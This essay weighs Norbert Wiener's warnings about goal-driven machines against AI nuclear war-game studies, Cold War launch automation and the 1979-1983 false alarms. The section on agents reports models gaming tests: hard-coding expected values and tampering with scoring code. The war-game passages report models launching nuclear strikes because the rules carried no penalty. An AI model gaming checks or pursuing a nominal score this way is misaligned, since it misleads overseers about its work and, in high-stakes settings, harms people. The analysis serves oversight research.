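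*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was the early study that set the pattern for later ones. Eight copies of the same model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and the countries tended to enter arms races. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

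Rivera and colleagues also cite an older result that is more relevant to Wiener. Emery (2021) found that heavily automated war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use than games that relied on people. One proposed explanation was that the computer models took too little account of the non-material harms of war. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, the models' scoring was incomplete in the way Wiener described.

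Escalation may be fairly easy to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising results from two simple interventions that a user without technical expertise could make. The experiment covered only one small model without safety training. Its scoring was also incomplete, because it measured escalation but not whether the countries achieved any of their other aims, so a country that surrendered at once would score very well.

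In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and territory decided who won. Nuclear weapons wore down both sides' forces, but the rules did not penalise civilian deaths.

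At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a random accident built into the game raised it to full strategic nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the rules. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in 17% of cases and never won. When whoever was ahead on a fixed turn would win, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. This looks like Wiener's machine following the definition of victory, but the deadline scenarios differed in other ways. In one, players read that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that used nuclear weapons was roughly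 following its instructions. Payne also cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests an incomplete score more directly. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest for a resource. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected to win, and there was no mention of civilians or morality. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and the enemy could not retaliate. In one version, Alpha already held 55% of the resource to the enemy's 10% and could guarantee a win by conventional means.

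With English prompts, four of the nine models still launched in all 30 runs of that version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of its runs, and in one it recommended the strike after noting that Alpha had "already won on points". GPT-5.2, reasoning in Japanese, gave as one reason that the rules included no penalty for launching. Both answers resemble Wiener's nominal victory, but the people who die are the enemy's, so the experiment does not show a machine sacrificing its own side.

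The same experiment also contains evidence against Wiener. He wrote that a machine playing for victory would not give "the slightest attention" to anything else, but Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when Alpha was ahead, although its prompt didn't mention civilians either. When Claude Sonnet reasoned in English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it brought up moral considerations unprompted and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. With Japanese prompts, it never launched from the winning position. Language models can supply some of what the father in "The Monkey's Paw" left unsaid, because they have learned from people who take it for granted. But Touchent shows that this depends heavily on the model and even on the language, so it is a poor substitute for a condition in the rules.

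Models escalate far less when the question doesn't involve winning a contest. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

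Both experiments tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models launched in every English run when Touchent told them to win a contest they were already winning, and almost never when Jensen and colleagues asked them to recommend a course of action in a crisis. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole contrast to the instruction to win. Still, the contrast fits Wiener's view that the definition of victory matters more than any general inclination of the machine.

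Jensen and colleagues also found a failure that Wiener did not predict. They asked each model each question five times, and on questions about escalation all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Wiener's machine would make the same bad choice whenever its score and the situation were the same, so a rehearsal could reveal the error. A rehearsal could miss the error in a model whose answers vary between runs, because the model might choose well then and badly in a real crisis.

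### Agents that pass the test and miss the task

Ordinary work provides more direct evidence, because AI agents there often have to pass an explicit test. An agent told to make a program pass its checks can repair the program or tamper with the checks, and a score that records only passes will be the same either way. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the model sometimes wrote code that returned the values a test expected instead of solving the general problem. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that models including OpenAI's o3 tampered with tests or scoring code to get higher scores.

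These cases support Wiener's claim that a machine can meet the stated test and defeat its purpose. They fit his comparison with magic less well. The monkey's paw grants wishes as worded because that is how it works, but when METR asked o3 about its cheating, o3 answered that this was not what the user wanted.

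## Why people might not stop the machine

A badly chosen score does harm only if the machine finishes before anyone steps in. Wiener doubted that people would step in, even if they had the means. They might realize too late what was happening, or rely on safety devices built for a different danger. Some officials might also want the machine to decide, to avoid answering for the result.

### Speed and missing information

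In his 1960 paper, Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine they build sooner or later. But the machine may finish its task before they understand it, which makes their criticism too late to matter. To stop a machine in time, someone has to notice a problem, work out what it means and act. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if his brakes are perfect. The delay is longer when the machine learns, because its designer no longer knows the purpose of many of its moves. This argument doesn't require the machine to have a will of its own, so Samuel's reply does not affect it.

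Wiener compared the people in charge of such a machine to patients with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about his position or whether he is about to fall. Wiener thought this could be as disabling as paralysis. Similarly, an operator may have a switch that would stop the machine at once but lack the information he needs to know that he should use it.

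Wiener also used Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," in which a boy orders a broom to fetch water, forgets the words that stop it, and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener added that if the boy had had to search his master's library for the right spell, he might have drowned before finding it. The story fits the argument less well than ataxia does, because the boy can see the flood and lacks only the means to stop it. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory is a better match, because he could halt production at any time but learns six months too late that he should have.

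Six months is not fast, and the factory example shows that a machine's speed matters only relative to how quickly bad news arrives. Wiener likewise wrote that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

### Fail-safe devices

In the early 1960s many people hoped that "fail-safe" devices, which break down harmlessly, would prevent an accidental nuclear war. In *God and Golem*, Wiener gives the example of a pump that empties itself when it fails instead of exploding. The US Air Force used the same idea for its bombers, which had to turn back at a set point unless they received a further order, so they would come home if the radio failed.

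Wiener considered fail-safe devices necessary but not sufficient. He thought they were legitimate and useful against a danger that engineers already understood, but worth very little against one that nobody had recognised, since the designer has to know which way of failing is harmless. He added that a remote threat to the whole human race might go unnoticed until it was upon us.

A machine with no connection to the weapons cannot fire them, whatever unforeseen fault it develops. But this restriction also prevents the machine from launching them quickly, which is what its supporters want it to do.

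### The gadget worshiper

Wiener's moral argument concerns what he called the gadget worshiper, an organiser or engineer who is impatient with people because they are unreliable and unpredictable. He surrounds himself with meek subordinates and is delighted that a machine can replace them, since it is fast and never talks back. Wiener knew the type best from American business but thought it existed under communism too.

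The gadget worshiper admires the machine's speed and accuracy, but may also want to shift the blame onto it. Wiener admitted that this second motive was harder to establish in any particular case. He compared it to the motive of castaways who draw lots to decide which of them the others will eat, and to the practice of giving some of a firing squad blanks so that each man can believe he did not fire a fatal shot. His third example was Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps and said at his trial that he had been following orders. Wiener had no doubt that the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war, on whichever side, would ease his conscience in the same way.

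The examples show that people want to escape responsibility, but not that machines make escaping it easier. Eichmann blamed his superiors, and the court hanged him anyway. A machine could plausibly be a better excuse than a superior because it seems objective and the official may not fully understand it, so it is hard to say what he should have done differently. But Wiener offers no case of an official who handed a decision to a machine for this reason.

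### Wiener's remedies

People usually achieve their goals by comparing their progress with what they expected, and turning back if something looks wrong. Wiener wanted a person to remain part of this feedback loop. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over if he saw a tree ahead.

Wiener also wanted to divide work between people and computers according to what each does well. Computers are faster and more uniform, while the brain can handle ideas that are still vague. He suggested that a translation machine could offer many versions of each sentence and leave an expert to choose. He particularly objected to giving the expert only a finished translation to approve, since criticism can begin much earlier. He thought medical machines should likewise help a doctor with a diagnosis but not complete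 it.

Wiener applied this to nuclear war in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview U.S. News & World Report published on 24 February 1964, less than a month before he died. He mocked the attitude of letting "Tin Mike" do it. He said some people wanted machines that would tell them when to push the button. He wanted systems that would show what happens after pushing it in many different circumstances, and "importantly, tell us when not to push the button".

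Such a system would need the same forecasts of damage that Wiener had dismissed as guesswork. Also, if the machine usually warns against a strike and one day gives no warning, a frightened government could easily take that as advice to go ahead. Still, mistaken advice to fire is worse than a mistaken warning, because nobody can recall a missile, while leaders who delay a strike can order it later as long as some of their weapons survive.

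### Launch computers in the Cold War

Wiener had no evidence that either power was considering using a learning machine to make the launch decision. In the 1964 interview he said only that he would be very surprised if nobody was considering it, because such ideas were circulating.

Information made public since then supports a weaker version of his guess. According to Lowther and McGiffin (2019) in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, both countries began automating attack detection, logistical planning, message traffic and weapon guidance in the 1960s. They describe SAGE, an early American command system, as perhaps a first attempt to use artificial intelligence in this field. But American leaders were reluctant to let computers make higher-level assessments or decide whether to launch.

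The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system it deployed in the 1980s because planners feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could fire command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. The fullest short account is in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who said that Perimeter was still working and Russia had improved it.

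Perimeter follows fixed conditions and has never learned from war games, so it differs from the machine Wiener feared. It could even make a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait out a doubtful warning. But a loss of communications, which made the bombers turn back, moves Perimeter closer to firing, and only the officers in the bunker and the other conditions can then prevent a launch.

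### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The American warning system gives the best evidence of how people behave when a computer shows them a nuclear attack. Satellites detected the heat of rocket engines, and radars then tracked the missiles. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers. The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from the Soviet Union, but missiles launched from a submarine near the coast could leave much less time.

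| Date | What the screens showed | What people did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass Soviet missile attack | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president | 8 minutes until NORAD judged that there was no attack |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 submarine missiles, then 200, then 2,020 land-based missiles | Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific | 3 minutes to NORAD's first "all clear", 33 to the end of the alert |
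| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 land-based missiles | Bomber crews started their engines again | Under 4 minutes to NORAD's formal "no", 17 to the end of the alert |
| 26 September 1983 | 1 American missile, then 4 more, on a Soviet system | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false | 23 minutes until he knew he was right |

In November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack somehow got into the live warning display. The eight-minute figure comes from the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The times for 1980 come mainly from a reconstruction by Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

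One of the American alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Brzezinski's assistant, William Odom, first told him of about 250 missiles, then of 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Odom also took a call, apparently in October 1979, about a single missile off the coast of Oregon, where a falling rocket body had triggered a false radar warning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, the call made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

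Investigators blamed the June 1980 false alarms on a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The designers had guarded against a dead line in a way that made a new kind of false warning possible. This is a strong example of Wiener's point about dangers that nobody has recognised.

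The same incidents produced something very like ataxia. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, found that NORAD could not see what its own computer was sending to the other command posts. Its staff could tell SAC that the sensors showed nothing, but they could not see the false message alarming SAC. NORAD later added a display to show what the computer was sending.

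Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The senators insisted the United States had not been close to nuclear war, and that starting the bombers' engines was a prudent step that SAC could reverse. Earlier experience supported them. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, a memorandum to Carter, Brzezinski (1978) had counted seven false alarms since 1960, and NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them.

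Congress's audit office, GAO, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Podvig thinks the officers followed their procedures for too long. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference nine minutes after NORAD had judged the information false, and the Pacific command post took off as a result. On 6 June, SAC sent its crews back to their aircraft although NORAD was deliberately running the faulty equipment to reproduce the error. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that the same alarms could have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also criticised officials for blaming cheap chips and individual mistakes instead of how they had organised the system. This was a milder form of the evasion Wiener described, because the officials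 blamed the machine only afterwards.

Petrov had less help than the Americans. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned that the United States would not begin a war with five missiles, distrusted the new satellites, and knew that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) probably gives him too much credit, because several levels of command stood above him and Soviet plans at the time called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. But he made the right judgement under great pressure, using knowledge that was not in the computer's alarm.

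### The case for more automation

Lowther and McGiffin draw the opposite lesson from short warning times. Bombers took hours to reach the United States and land-based missiles take about 30 minutes, but a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They fear that a president may soon have no time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They therefore suggest that the president could choose responses in advance, and artificial intelligence could then detect the attack, pick one of those responses and direct it. Unlike Perimeter, the system would act on its own assessment of the threat.

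They present this as one of four options and admit that all four carry serious risks. They also concede Wiener's point that a machine cannot practise nuclear war the way a program practises Go, so they expect a learning system to be much harder to design than one that matches an attack to a planned response.

O'Brien (2019) replies in *Whither Skynet?* that the threat has not changed so much. Russia's new glide vehicles are harder to track than ordinary long-range missiles, but they are slower over a long flight, which gives leaders more time. Submarines could already fire hard-to-detect cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. O'Brien also doubts that a computer could cope with the data. A Go program always knows where the stones are, but an enemy will feed false information to a military computer's sensors before a war and destroy those sensors once the fighting starts. He accepts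 computers as an aid to decisions, but quotes an IBM training document from the 1970s: "a computer can never be held accountable". Wiener's gadget worshiper is attracted to machines because they can't be held accountable.

The false alarms only partly support O'Brien's argument. In June 1980 a simple program that compared NORAD's message with the raw sensor data would have rejected the alarm at once, and afterwards SAC told its duty officers to make that comparison under most conditions. Automation can therefore help find reasons to doubt a warning, but using it to fire faster removes the minutes in which Odom could make his third call.

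A country can also relieve the time pressure without handing the decision to a machine. Lowther and McGiffin's own first option is to ensure that enough weapons and command posts would survive a first strike for the president to wait and then respond. They object that the strike would kill many Americans and could destroy much of the command system. But an automatic launch would not save those people either, since retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight. O'Brien suggests cheaper steps toward the same goal, such as mobile command posts and letting the president's aircraft refuel in the air.

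### Human control and human approval

Governments have generally promised to leave the decision with people. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over that decision. Russia, which owns Perimeter, took no part in their statement. The statement was not legally binding, did not define control and did not provide for inspections. Biden left office two months later, so the statement's value has since depended on what later American governments and China choose to do.

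A president who had six minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation could satisfy the Lima statement. He would probably not satisfy Wiener, who wanted the person with the power to say no to also know enough, in time, to see when he should. The officers of 1980 could look at data straight from the satellites and some of the radars, and Petrov knew something about how wars begin. Podvig asks what would have happened if their screens had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead of a number. A call to NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its conclusion either.

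Approval within minutes could come closer to Wiener's standard if the president saw evidence that did not pass through the same computer, had several options, and could let the time run out without launching anything. Even then, he would have no experience of a nuclear war against which to check the machine's advice, whereas Wiener's translator can reject a bad sentence because he knows both languages.
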